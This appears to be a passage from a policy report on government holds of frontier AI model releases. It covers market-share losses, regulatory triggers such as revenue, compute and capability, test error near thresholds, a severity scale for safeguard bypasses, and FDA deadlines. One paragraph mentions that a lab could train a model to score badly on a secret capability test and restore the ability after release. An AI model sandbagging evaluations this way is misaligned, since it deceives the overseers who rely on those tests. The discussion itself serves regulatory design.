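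### Following the same customers

To isolate the effect of the hold, an analyst would need records of what the same customers spent with every lab before, during and after it. The analyst could then compare customers who had taken up Fable 5 in its first three days with similar customers who had not. Subtracting one group's change in spending from the other's, a method called difference-in-differences, would remove the effects of GLM-5.2's launch and any general change in prices if they affected both groups equally. But people who try a new model within three days are also likely to try GLM that quickly, so a careful study would check how the two groups had behaved at earlier launches when there was no hold.

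*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this design for a different question, whether losing Fable 5 made programmers less productive. It compares 297 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and combine code, who used Fable 5 before the recall with a control group of 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can record which model helped write each proposed change, and Hua compared the share of proposals that developers accepted into their projects within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may be zero.

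That result leaves out any benefit that acceptance rates don't measure. Developers were already accepting more than nine in ten proposals before Fable 5 arrived, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua examined, 95 per cent of accepted proposals had been accepted by their own authors. Still, if many customers noticed little difference between the two models, few had a strong reason to leave Anthropic while the better one was unavailable.

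The study's records of model use are more direct evidence about market share. In the three days before the recall, 82.3 per cent of these developers' Claude-assisted proposals named Fable 5. During the hold, 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also sells. In the two weeks after access returned, only 26.9 per cent named Fable 5.

Most of the developers' Claude work therefore stayed with Anthropic, but most of it did not go back to the held model. Habit can't explain all of the low return rate, because people try a new model heavily in its first days and, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, Fable 5 came back with a weekly usage cap and, from July 7, less generous billing. The records also don't capture work that developers moved to another lab's tool, which matters most for competition. Linking Hua's two groups to their spending with all labs would fill that gap.

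No such comparison is possible for GPT-5.6, because only a small preview group had used it before the hold. An analyst would instead have to compare its adoption with that of earlier OpenAI models, which is weaker evidence because each model launched against different competitors.

### Revenue and business adoption

Ramp, a payments company, tracks what American businesses spend on AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) measures each lab's share by counting the businesses that pay it anything. In June Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 points to 42.4 per cent, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1 to 39.5. The hold didn't stop Anthropic from adding business customers, but a firm that moved half its spending to OpenAI and kept one Claude subscription would still count toward Anthropic's share.

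*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), by the business payment card issuer Slash, puts Anthropic's share of AI spending at 47.6 per cent in June and 67.9 per cent in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9 to 30.0 per cent. A 20-point swing is implausibly large for a model that had been on sale for three days, even though the pattern looks like a recall followed by a recovery. Slash attributes the volatility partly to occasional large charges from single customers.

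Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the month after the hold. Fable 5's daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the recall, and nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Few teams had time to try the model in June, and a full month on sale would bring in many more even if every early user came back, so the share of new teams doesn't show whether the original users left for good. That would require the fraction of June's teams that returned, which is missing.

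| Source | What it measures | Anthropic in May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Share of spending through its gateway, at list prices | 65% | 61% | 65.1% |
| Ramp | Share of American businesses paying the lab anything | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Slash | Share of card spending on AI platforms | not given | 47.6% | 67.9% |

Company revenue comes closest to the quantity in the formula. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported for the Financial Times that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the hold, and then rebounded. The company's annualised revenue (one month's sales times 12) was $47bn in May and $65bn in July. By late August, OpenAI's had grown 35 per cent in the quarter to more than $40bn, and people with knowledge of the matter credited the GPT-5.6 launch. That launch succeeded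 despite a 13-day delay, though nobody can know how much better it would have gone on June 26.

These figures suggest that Anthropic's direct loss was very roughly between $110m and $320m. If its annualised revenue in June would have been about $55bn, it was earning about $150m a day. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5 made up 11.4 per cent of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in its first month back, which would be about $17m a day, or $320m over 19 days. Anthropic would have lost all of that only if every Fable 5 customer had gone to a rival. If they had all switched to Opus 4.8 instead, the loss would have been about $110m, since *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that running the same set of tests cost a third less with Opus 4.8 ($3,753) than with Fable 5 ($5,631).

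The $110m to $320m is 4 to 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over those days, and Hua's evidence on developers suggests the lower half of that range. The calculation assumes that all of Anthropic's customers behave like its business customers and would have taken up Fable 5 in June as readily as in July. It also leaves out lasting effects. Hammond quotes Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, as saying that data retention rules imposed by the administration had hampered the model's adoption, an effect that continued after the hold ended.

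Price probably limited Fable 5's sales more than the hold did. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. In July it earned about three quarters as much as Sol from businesses that use Ramp. By late August, Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5 had overtaken it.

Soon after the recall, the research firm Forrester judged that enterprises had suffered little harm because most had not yet built Fable 5 into anything. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that a later suspension could be much worse. Forrester formed this opinion without usage data, but it makes sense, because a model that has been on sale for six months has many more customers with products built on it than a new one.

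Forrester advised its clients to make models interchangeable by testing fallbacks in advance and building software that can redirect work between labs. Firms that do this will leave a held model faster and return to it more easily. A future hold would then cause a larger direct loss of market share but a smaller lasting one.

### Do holds help Chinese and open-weight labs?

On July 16, a week after GPT-5.6's release, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic in June, called this "how you lose the AI race" and warned the United States against bogging itself down in rules. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* pairs the remark with a CNBC report, published as Kimi K3 arrived, that the administration was now approving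 the labs' lists of early partners. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla instead blamed immigration policy, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned why American firms were spending so much more than Chinese ones.

Sacks's basic argument is sound. A gate on American labs does not slow a lab in Beijing, so even if every American lab is held for the same length of time, sales shift to labs that aren't held. Foreign customers have an extra reason to look elsewhere because the June order was aimed at them, and anyone who fears another recall has a reason to prefer open-weight models. Forrester told clients that fleeing to a non-American provider would be a mistake, but in the same note it recommended exploring locally run models and foreign providers as backups.

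The timing fits less well. Both American holds had ended before Kimi K3 went on sale, so they took no sales from Moonshot's American rivals in the model's first weeks, and Moonshot must have trained it before the June recall. If holds were the main cause of the rise of open-weight models, the rise should have slowed once they ended, but it sped up. On Vercel's gateway, these labs went from 11 per cent of tokens in April to 29 per cent in June and 36 per cent in July. Their share of spending stayed under 4 per cent from April to June, then more than doubled to 8.6 per cent in July, and Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90 per cent of the increase. Google lost the most spending that month, and the government had not held back any of its models.

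Ramp's businesses moved much more slowly, but at least as steadily. The share of AI-buying businesses that use model-serving platforms, Ramp's proxy for open-weight and Chinese models, was 4.5 per cent in January, 5.8 per cent in June and 6.1 per cent in July. It reached 6.4 per cent in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The figures show no jump or dip around the weeks of the holds. Of the businesses using these platforms in June, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding a supplier rather than switching.

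Price and quality explain most of this. In Taboga's cost comparison, the same set of tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2, about an eighth of the cost with Fable 5. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* placed GLM-5.2 in the same tier as the most expensive American models. The tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, about 29 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model ran at less than half the speed. Within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Such limits cap the sales that a supplier outside the gate can take.

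Investors seem to have seen Kimi K3 mainly as a threat to other Chinese labs. Taboga finds that between July 15 and 17, shares in the Chinese labs Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, and MiniMax fell 35.1 and 17.1 per cent. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet publicly traded, fell 5.0 and 1.8 per cent. The comparison is only suggestive, because those futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges, and earnings reports and a war were also moving markets at the time.

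On this evidence, the holds of 2026 added at most slightly to the gains open-weight labs were already making. Longer holds could have a larger effect. A 19-day gap gives customers little time to rebuild their software around a Chinese model, but a hold of several months, or a series of them, would give cautious buyers a reason to do so. Suppliers outside Washington's reach may also face restrictions from their own governments. Axios cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had met with technology firms to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

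### Delays that labs choose

Labs also postpone releases voluntarily. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a government gate had held the same model through October, the gate would not have reduced OpenAI's market share.

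The loss formula should therefore count only the days between the date on which the lab would have released the model anyway and the actual release date. Suppose the lab in the invented example needed ten more days for its own safety work. If the government's 19-day review runs at the same time, it delays the release by nine days and the direct loss is $54m. If officials start only when the lab has finished, all 19 days count and the loss is $114m.

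For Fable 5, the extra delay was the full 19 days, since Anthropic had no plan to withdraw it. For GPT-5.6, it was probably close to 13 days, although some of the changes OpenAI made during the hold might have delayed the launch anyway. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it could be anywhere from zero to 13 days, because nobody outside Google knows when the company would have launched without government testing.

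## Should the rule attach to the firm, the compute or the capability?

A gate moves market share when it treats competing models differently, so its effect on competition depends heavily on the trigger, the fact about a lab or its model that brings the model under review. Governments have used the size of the company, the computing power ("compute") used in training, and the model's measured abilities. Each of these stands in for danger, which nobody can measure fully, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "imperfect proxies". Most laws that use thresholds impose safety and disclosure duties, not holds, but they show how a hold based on the same test would work.

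### Revenue lines and orders that name one company

The strictest duties in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) apply to a "large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies the same two tests. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

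A company above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and, by the time it launches a model, a summary of its risk assessments. A company above only the compute threshold has lighter reporting duties. New York also bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Neither law makes release depend on a model's test results.

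The revenue threshold covers some of the wrong companies and misses others. *More on SB 53* points out that it counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. A bank that trained one very large model would have the full set of duties, while a start-up with $5bn from investors and few customers would not. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab whose sales jumped from $100m to $3bn would also avoid those duties until the following January. California's legislators acknowledged in the law itself that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future.

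A lab can't get under the revenue threshold by splitting itself up, because its affiliates' revenue counts. But only companies under common control are affiliates, so the revenue of a large investor that doesn't control the lab is excluded. A lab near the threshold could also delay a big contract until January to stay under it. The threshold should become outdated fairly slowly, although only legislators can change it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments raised it from $100m to $500m and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes once a year.

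If a hold depended on this revenue test, a lab with $510m in revenue would have to wait while a rival with $490m sold an identical model. An order that names one company is even more selective, because it doesn't restrict even a much larger rival. The June 12 directive covered only Anthropic's two models. The government has also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*).

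Officials can issue an order against one lab's model in a day, even for a danger that no threshold was designed to catch, and the lab can't use accounting tricks to avoid it. But the order doesn't cover other labs' models that can do the same things, and it goes out of date as soon as another lab releases one. It also gives labs a reason to lobby for orders against each other. Officials could keep the speed and remove much of the unfairness by describing in the order the behaviour that justifies it, then applying the order to any other model that behaves the same way.

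### Training compute in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to require corrective measures and to fine providers up to €15m or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not make labs wait for approval. The closest it comes to a hold is in a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories commit to confirming their safety framework at least two weeks before launch.

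A lab can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or the lab learns that it will. The lab may argue, with its notification, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it can do this by showing either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

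The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. A designated lab must wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment, and it must give new reasons. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of revenue halves every twelve weeks, so it would lose more than three quarters of that share during the wait.

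A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months, so the largest training runs grow tenfold in roughly 20 months. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice, assumed that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned in 2025 that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

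A threshold that is too low burdens labs well behind the frontier, some of them European. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, a delay that *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes as an early test of the Act. The Commission had also put off work on the criteria for designating models, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

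A compute threshold also misses some capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Such models perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the EU's threshold does not account for this compute.

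Labs can stay under a compute threshold by not counting failed training runs or the compute they spent generating synthetic training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that rules allowing developers to exclude discarded versions and repeated work would hide large parts of development from regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators rely on figures the developers report themselves, so they have little means of catching an undercount.

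Distillation, in which a lab trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is another way to stay below a compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap by including the original model's compute in the test for whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). New York's law originally covered distilled models too, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

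These faults matter less if crossing the compute threshold leads only to a test. Before training starts, a lab knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can tell whether to expect a test. *Beyond Training* also recommends keeping such thresholds as a preliminary screen.

### A classified test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409 attaches to what a model can do, which is closer to the danger than the firm or the compute is. It covers only hacking, and the test and threshold are secret. Reddy notes that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part, so if a lab doesn't take part, its model never receives the label. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration "regularly" prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". "Regularly" overstates the two holds on record, but the complaint about criteria is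 fair.

A lab could try to game the test by training a model to do badly on similar tasks, then restoring the ability after release. Keeping the test questions secret makes this harder, because a lab can't easily train against them if it has never seen them. A simpler tactic is to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by discovering such abilities would reward developers for not investigating their own models.

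Cheaper chips and better training methods don't make a capability threshold outdated, because it is based on what a model can do. But as models improve, a score that only one model reached in June may be common a year later, and reviewers then have a long queue. A definition relative to the best current models avoids this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Under that definition, though, a dangerous model would no longer be reviewed once it fell more than a year behind.

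California's law asks officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Judged by those standards, a direct measure of capability does badly:

| Trigger | Can a lab tell in advance that it is covered? | Can outsiders check? | What makes the trigger out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, if the accounts are public or audited | Market growth |
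| Order naming a company | No | The name, but often not the reasons | A similar release by a rival |
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Only from the lab's own figures | Larger training runs and more efficient methods |
| Measured capability | Not before testing | Not while the test is secret | General improvement in models |

### The case for regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for a firm-based rule. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1bn on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike a revenue test, it would cover a well-funded start-up with no customers, and including planned spending avoids a one-year lag in coverage.

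Supporters of firm-based rules argue that the list of frontier companies, five to ten in the United States, changes much less often than the list of their models. A rule about companies therefore needs fewer updates, and legislators who are not engineers can follow the changes. It also avoids disputes over when an altered model counts as a new one. A rule about capabilities is harder to apply, because dangerous properties may appear during training, when developers find them hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which ones matter.

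Some risks also don't come from any single model. A lab might let a foreign government steal a training method, employ a saboteur, or combine several models that would be harmless separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI labs to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions. A lapse inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

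Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1bn. They reply that the law can already treat connected companies as one, and that with so few frontier labs the manoeuvre would be obvious. The second, harder objection is that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies below the threshold. They accept that their rule would then be insufficient, and admit that they have no very good answer for the systems it leaves out. That problem may be close if Chinese systems have already caught up on cybersecurity, as the two evaluations reported in June suggest.

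Their case is persuasive for duties that continue all year, such as guarding secrets, reporting incidents and submitting to audits. It is weaker for holds, which are decisions about one product, like the approval of a drug. Michelle Lopes Maldonado objects in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that compute thresholds may subject models with identical capabilities to different rules. A $1bn spending threshold would do the same to two equal models if one lab had spent $1.1bn and the other $0.9bn. It could also hold a large lab's cheap, weak models along with its strong one, as happened in June when OpenAI's Terra and Luna were held along with Sol.

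A capability rule treats equally capable models the same, whoever made them. It also encourages labs to make their models safer, whereas a spending rule encourages a lab near the threshold to spend less. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI consult industry, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. Industry's role would need oversight, because the labs consulted would be helping to decide which rivals the definition covers.

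The two approaches work better together. Spending or compute could decide which labs must submit a model for testing, and the test result alone could decide whether the model waits. A lab that the first rule caught unnecessarily would then lose only the time needed for a test, and might lose none if it ran the test alongside its safety work. A power to call in a model from a small lab, like the Commission's power to designate, would cover the cases that the first rule missed. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for something like this, saying that a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities might be reasonable, although they would want legislators to draft it cautiously.

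### When two models fall close to the line

A capability rule treats labs equally only if its test can tell their models apart. Suppose reviewers hold any model that scores 70 or more. The test has a standard error of 2 points, so repeated scores for the same model fall within 2 points of its true score about two thirds of the time. Lab A's model has a true score of 69 and Lab B's has a true score of 71.

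Reviewers wrongly hold A's model if its measured score is at least 1 point too high, and wrongly clear B's if its score is more than 1 point too low. One point is half a standard error, so if the errors are normally distributed, each mistake has a 31 per cent chance of happening. If the errors are also independent, there is about a 10 per cent chance (0.31 × 0.31) that reviewers hold the weaker model while the stronger one goes on sale.

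| Result | One test each | Average of four tests each |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hold only the stronger model (correct) | 48% | 71% |
| Officials hold both | 21% | 13% |
| Officials hold neither | 21% | 13% |
| Officials hold only the weaker model | 10% | 3% |

With a single test, the reviewers get both decisions right less than half the time. Averaging four tests halves the standard error to 1 and makes a reversal much rarer. But averaging reduces only random error. If the testers are worse at drawing out the abilities of B's model than of A's, the average will have the same bias as a single test.

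Officials must also fix the number of tests in advance. If a lab could ask for a retest after each bad result and keep its best score, B's model would score below the threshold within three tries 67 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent on a single test. Retests also take time, and a lab that needs them will object if its rival passed on the first attempt.

Reviewers could replace the line with a band, clearing every model below 68, holding every model above 72, and giving those in between more tests or a short fixed wait. The chance of clearing B's model outright while holding A's would fall from 10 per cent to under 0.5 per cent. Each model would have a 62 per cent chance of landing in the band, so the reviewers would do more work. An error could still put a model on the wrong side of 68 or 72, but it would matter less, because release differs less from a few more tests than from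 a full hold.

If the government published its testing methods, labs could catch mistakes that further testing would only repeat. It could keep the questions secret and still publish the number of runs, the tools available to the model, the version tested, the size of the error and the rule for close scores. If testers examined A's model with its safeguards off and B's with them on, for example, A could point this out. Under the June order, officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab may never learn whether it missed the threshold by one point or twenty. Publishing the threshold is riskier, because labs could aim to score just below it, at 69. A band reduces the reward for this, since a score of 69 would still lead to further tests.

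### Danger beyond what is already on sale

Another approach compares a new model with products customers can already buy, and holds it back only for the danger it adds. Anthropic relied on this idea in June when it argued that weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done. It also uses a version of the idea in its own safeguards. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find, but not flaws that many of them could.

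Comparing a new model with those already on sale makes sense for competition. If Lab B's model can do nothing dangerous that Lab A's does not already do for paying customers, holding B's back protects few people and gives A extra sales. California and New York accept a narrow version of this comparison. Under both laws, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statutes' term for a general-purpose model. A lab can therefore point to a textbook as an existing source, but not to a rival's chatbot.

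Excluding rival models guards against a flaw in the broader test: small steps add up. Suppose the best model on sale scores 60 for danger, and reviewers hold a new model only if it scores more than 5 points above the best one available. Labs then release models that score 64, 68, 72, 76 and 80. Each is only 4 points above the last, so reviewers hold none of them, although the danger score has risen by 20 points. A fixed line at 70 would have held the third. A lab with a model at 68 could also release a weakened version at 64 first, so that the full version adds only 4 points.

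The test also penalises whichever lab reaches a capability level first. Suppose Lab A finishes a model scoring 66 on day 0 and waits until day 30 to release it. Lab B finishes a model with the same score on day 31 and releases it immediately, because the test now compares it with A's model. A finished 31 days before B but released only one day earlier.

Fixing the comparison for a year would help with both problems. If every new model had to stay within 5 points of the best one on sale in January, the model scoring 68 would trigger a hold, and B's model, at 66, would face the same review as A's. Reviewers could shorten B's wait if they had already learned from A's model which safeguards worked. But a hold on either lab achieves little once anyone can download an open-weight model with the same ability. Nobody can recall such a model, so officials would need a way to update the comparison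 early when one is released.

### Who should own the scale for safeguard failures?

A model that passes a review can still become dangerous if someone finds a way around its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft severity scale that would give labs and officials a common measure of such failures. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

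A grader scores each bypass on added ability, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery, and the scores add up to a provisional level. A zero for added ability ends the process at CJS-0, however easy the technique is to use. Otherwise, the grader may set the final level higher than the provisional one, for example because the lab has no quick fix, but never lower.

The score for added ability depends on what is already available, so a grade can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell would have scored above zero when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

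The scale would have narrowed the dispute over Amazon's report in June. If the weaker models could do the same work, the finding would have been a CJS-0 unless a grader used the power to raise it. Officials and Anthropic could have settled most of the argument by running those models, which takes much less than 19 days.

Whoever controls the grading scale can affect rivals' sales. A lab knows its own safeguards in detail but gains from low grades, while its competitors gain from high ones, so neither Anthropic nor Amazon would be a neutral grader of Fable 5. The choice of grader is especially important because the grader can raise a grade but not lower it.

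One candidate is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules for its members under a government supervisor. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI and argues that careful design of the body and its relationship with the supervisor can limit the risk that industry captures it. Members could appeal its decisions to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Software security offers a looser model. The non-profit association FIRST, whose members include security teams from many companies and governments, maintains the standard scale for rating software flaws, so no single vendor owns the scale.

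A similar association, open to every frontier lab, could maintain the scale for AI. Testers with no stake in any lab should grade individual bypasses. CAISI is the obvious choice because, by Anthropic's account, it has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, but it would need more money and staff. The government would decide what action each level requires and publish those rules in advance. If the published rule had required a fix for a CJS-1 and a withdrawal only for a CJS-4, officials on June 12 would have had to name a grade before they asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down.

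## What does drug approval show about queues and deadlines?

If a rule requires a model to be reviewed, someone has to do the review while the lab waits. The FDA has reviewed drugs this way for decades. Drug companies compete to get through review first, Congress has pressed the agency to work faster, and the FDA publishes enough dates for outsiders to measure the effects.

Companies collect most of the evidence on a new drug before they apply. According to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), human trials typically last five to ten years, and an application can run to more than 100,000 pages. FDA staff have 60 days to check that the application is complete. They then study the trial results, the manufacturing process and the proposed label, which tells doctors whom to treat and at what dose. The agency either approves the drug or sends a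 letter listing the problems, which the company can fix before reapplying.

A drug's patent keeps running while the company waits for approval. The 1984 Hatch-Waxman Act can restore up to five years of the lost patent time. A patent on one molecule doesn't stop a rival from selling a different molecule that works the same way, so several companies often pursue the same idea at once. A Tufts University study, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, covered drug classes whose first member was approved between 2005 and 2011. When the first drug in a class was approved, 90 per cent of the drugs that later joined had entered human trials.

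### What it is worth to be approved first

SmithKline launched Tagamet, an ulcer drug that reduces stomach acid, in the United States in 1977, and rivals followed with Zantac in 1983, Pepcid in 1986 and Axid in 1988. *The Roles of Marketing, Product Quality, and Price Competition* (Berndt, Bui and colleagues, 1996) used monthly data on sales, prices and sales representatives' visits to doctors to estimate that each later drug would sell about 40 per cent less than the one before it if price, quality and marketing were equal. On that estimate, the fourth drug would sell about a fifth as much as the first (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22).

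Zantac overtook Tagamet by January 1988 even though it had arrived six years later and cost more. Its maker, Glaxo, marketed it heavily, and doctors knew of fewer bad interactions with other medicines. The FDA also approved Zantac for acid reflux in 1986, nearly five years before it approved Tagamet for the same condition, and a company may not promote a use that the agency hasn't approved. Berndt and colleagues found that the earlier approval gave Zantac a small advantage that was only marginally statistically significant. Their estimate of the effect of entry order comes from four drugs, so it can't fully separate that effect from other differences between the drugs.

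Studies with more drugs suggest that the length of the lead matters. Cha and Yu (2014), in *Pharma’s first-to-market advantage*, examined 492 launches in 131 classes for the consultancy McKinsey. Ten years after a class began, its first drug had a market share that was, on average, six percentage points above an equal split. A lead of three years or more brought a sizeable advantage, but they call a lead of a year or less "meaningless".

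In 2013, Schulze and Ringel of the Boston Consulting Group studied whether it is better for a company to have the first drug in a class or the best one. They examined 53 drugs in 15 classes, according to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*. A superior drug that launched second lost only 12 per cent of its potential value. Superior drugs that launched two to five years after the first achieved 38 per cent of their potential value, and those that launched more than five years after it achieved about 17 per cent. Schulze and Ringel concluded that being best had once been as good as being first, but that this had become less true.

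L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late* (2025) found a similar gap among drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2023. Followers approved within two years of the first drug averaged about $1,120m in US sales in their fifth year, while later ones averaged about $380m. The faster group had only 28 drugs, against 161 in the slower one. Companies with a strong drug may also have worked faster, which could explain some of the gap.

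These studies may understate the penalty for being late, because Cha and Yu included only drugs with more than $100m in annual sales, and Schulze and Ringel included only classes with at least one large seller. Even so, a few weeks between two FDA decisions should rarely determine who leads a drug market. Companies still pay for speed, because every month saved adds a month of sales before the patent expires.

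### What the review clock did

In 1991 the average drug review took 33 months. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to act on 90 per cent of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to the Harvard News Office. Congress shortened the goal to ten months in 1997. Drugs that offer a significant improvement over existing treatments get a "priority review" with a goal of six months. For genuinely new drugs, both periods now start after the FDA's 60-day check that the application is complete.

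By 2001 the average review had fallen to 19 months, though no law required the FDA to meet the goals, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But missing them put tens of millions of dollars of its staff budget at risk, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). The goals require only a decision, so the agency can also meet them by rejecting a drug.

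Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and calculated how likely the FDA was to approve a waiting drug in each month of its review. Once the FDA had review-time goals, approvals of priority drugs bunched in the sixth month, when the chance of approval was about eight times as high as in the fourth. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month, then moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the goal to ten months. That shift is hard to explain except as an effect of the goal.

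It is much less certain whether the bunching made drugs less safe. In a 2008 study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter first argued that it did. They found that 14 per cent of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning (the FDA's most serious kind), compared with 3 per cent of other drugs.

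The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes an FDA deputy director as saying that the great majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. Those are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few changes to the list could noticeably alter the result. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs counted as near a deadline, since 88 of 314 is far from a great majority.

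The 2012 study covered a longer period and used more measures of safety. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers under pressure cut short the final discussions about warnings and labels. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replying from the FDA side of the dispute in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the study contains clear data errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. With a corrected data set and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship between approval near a deadline and later safety problems.

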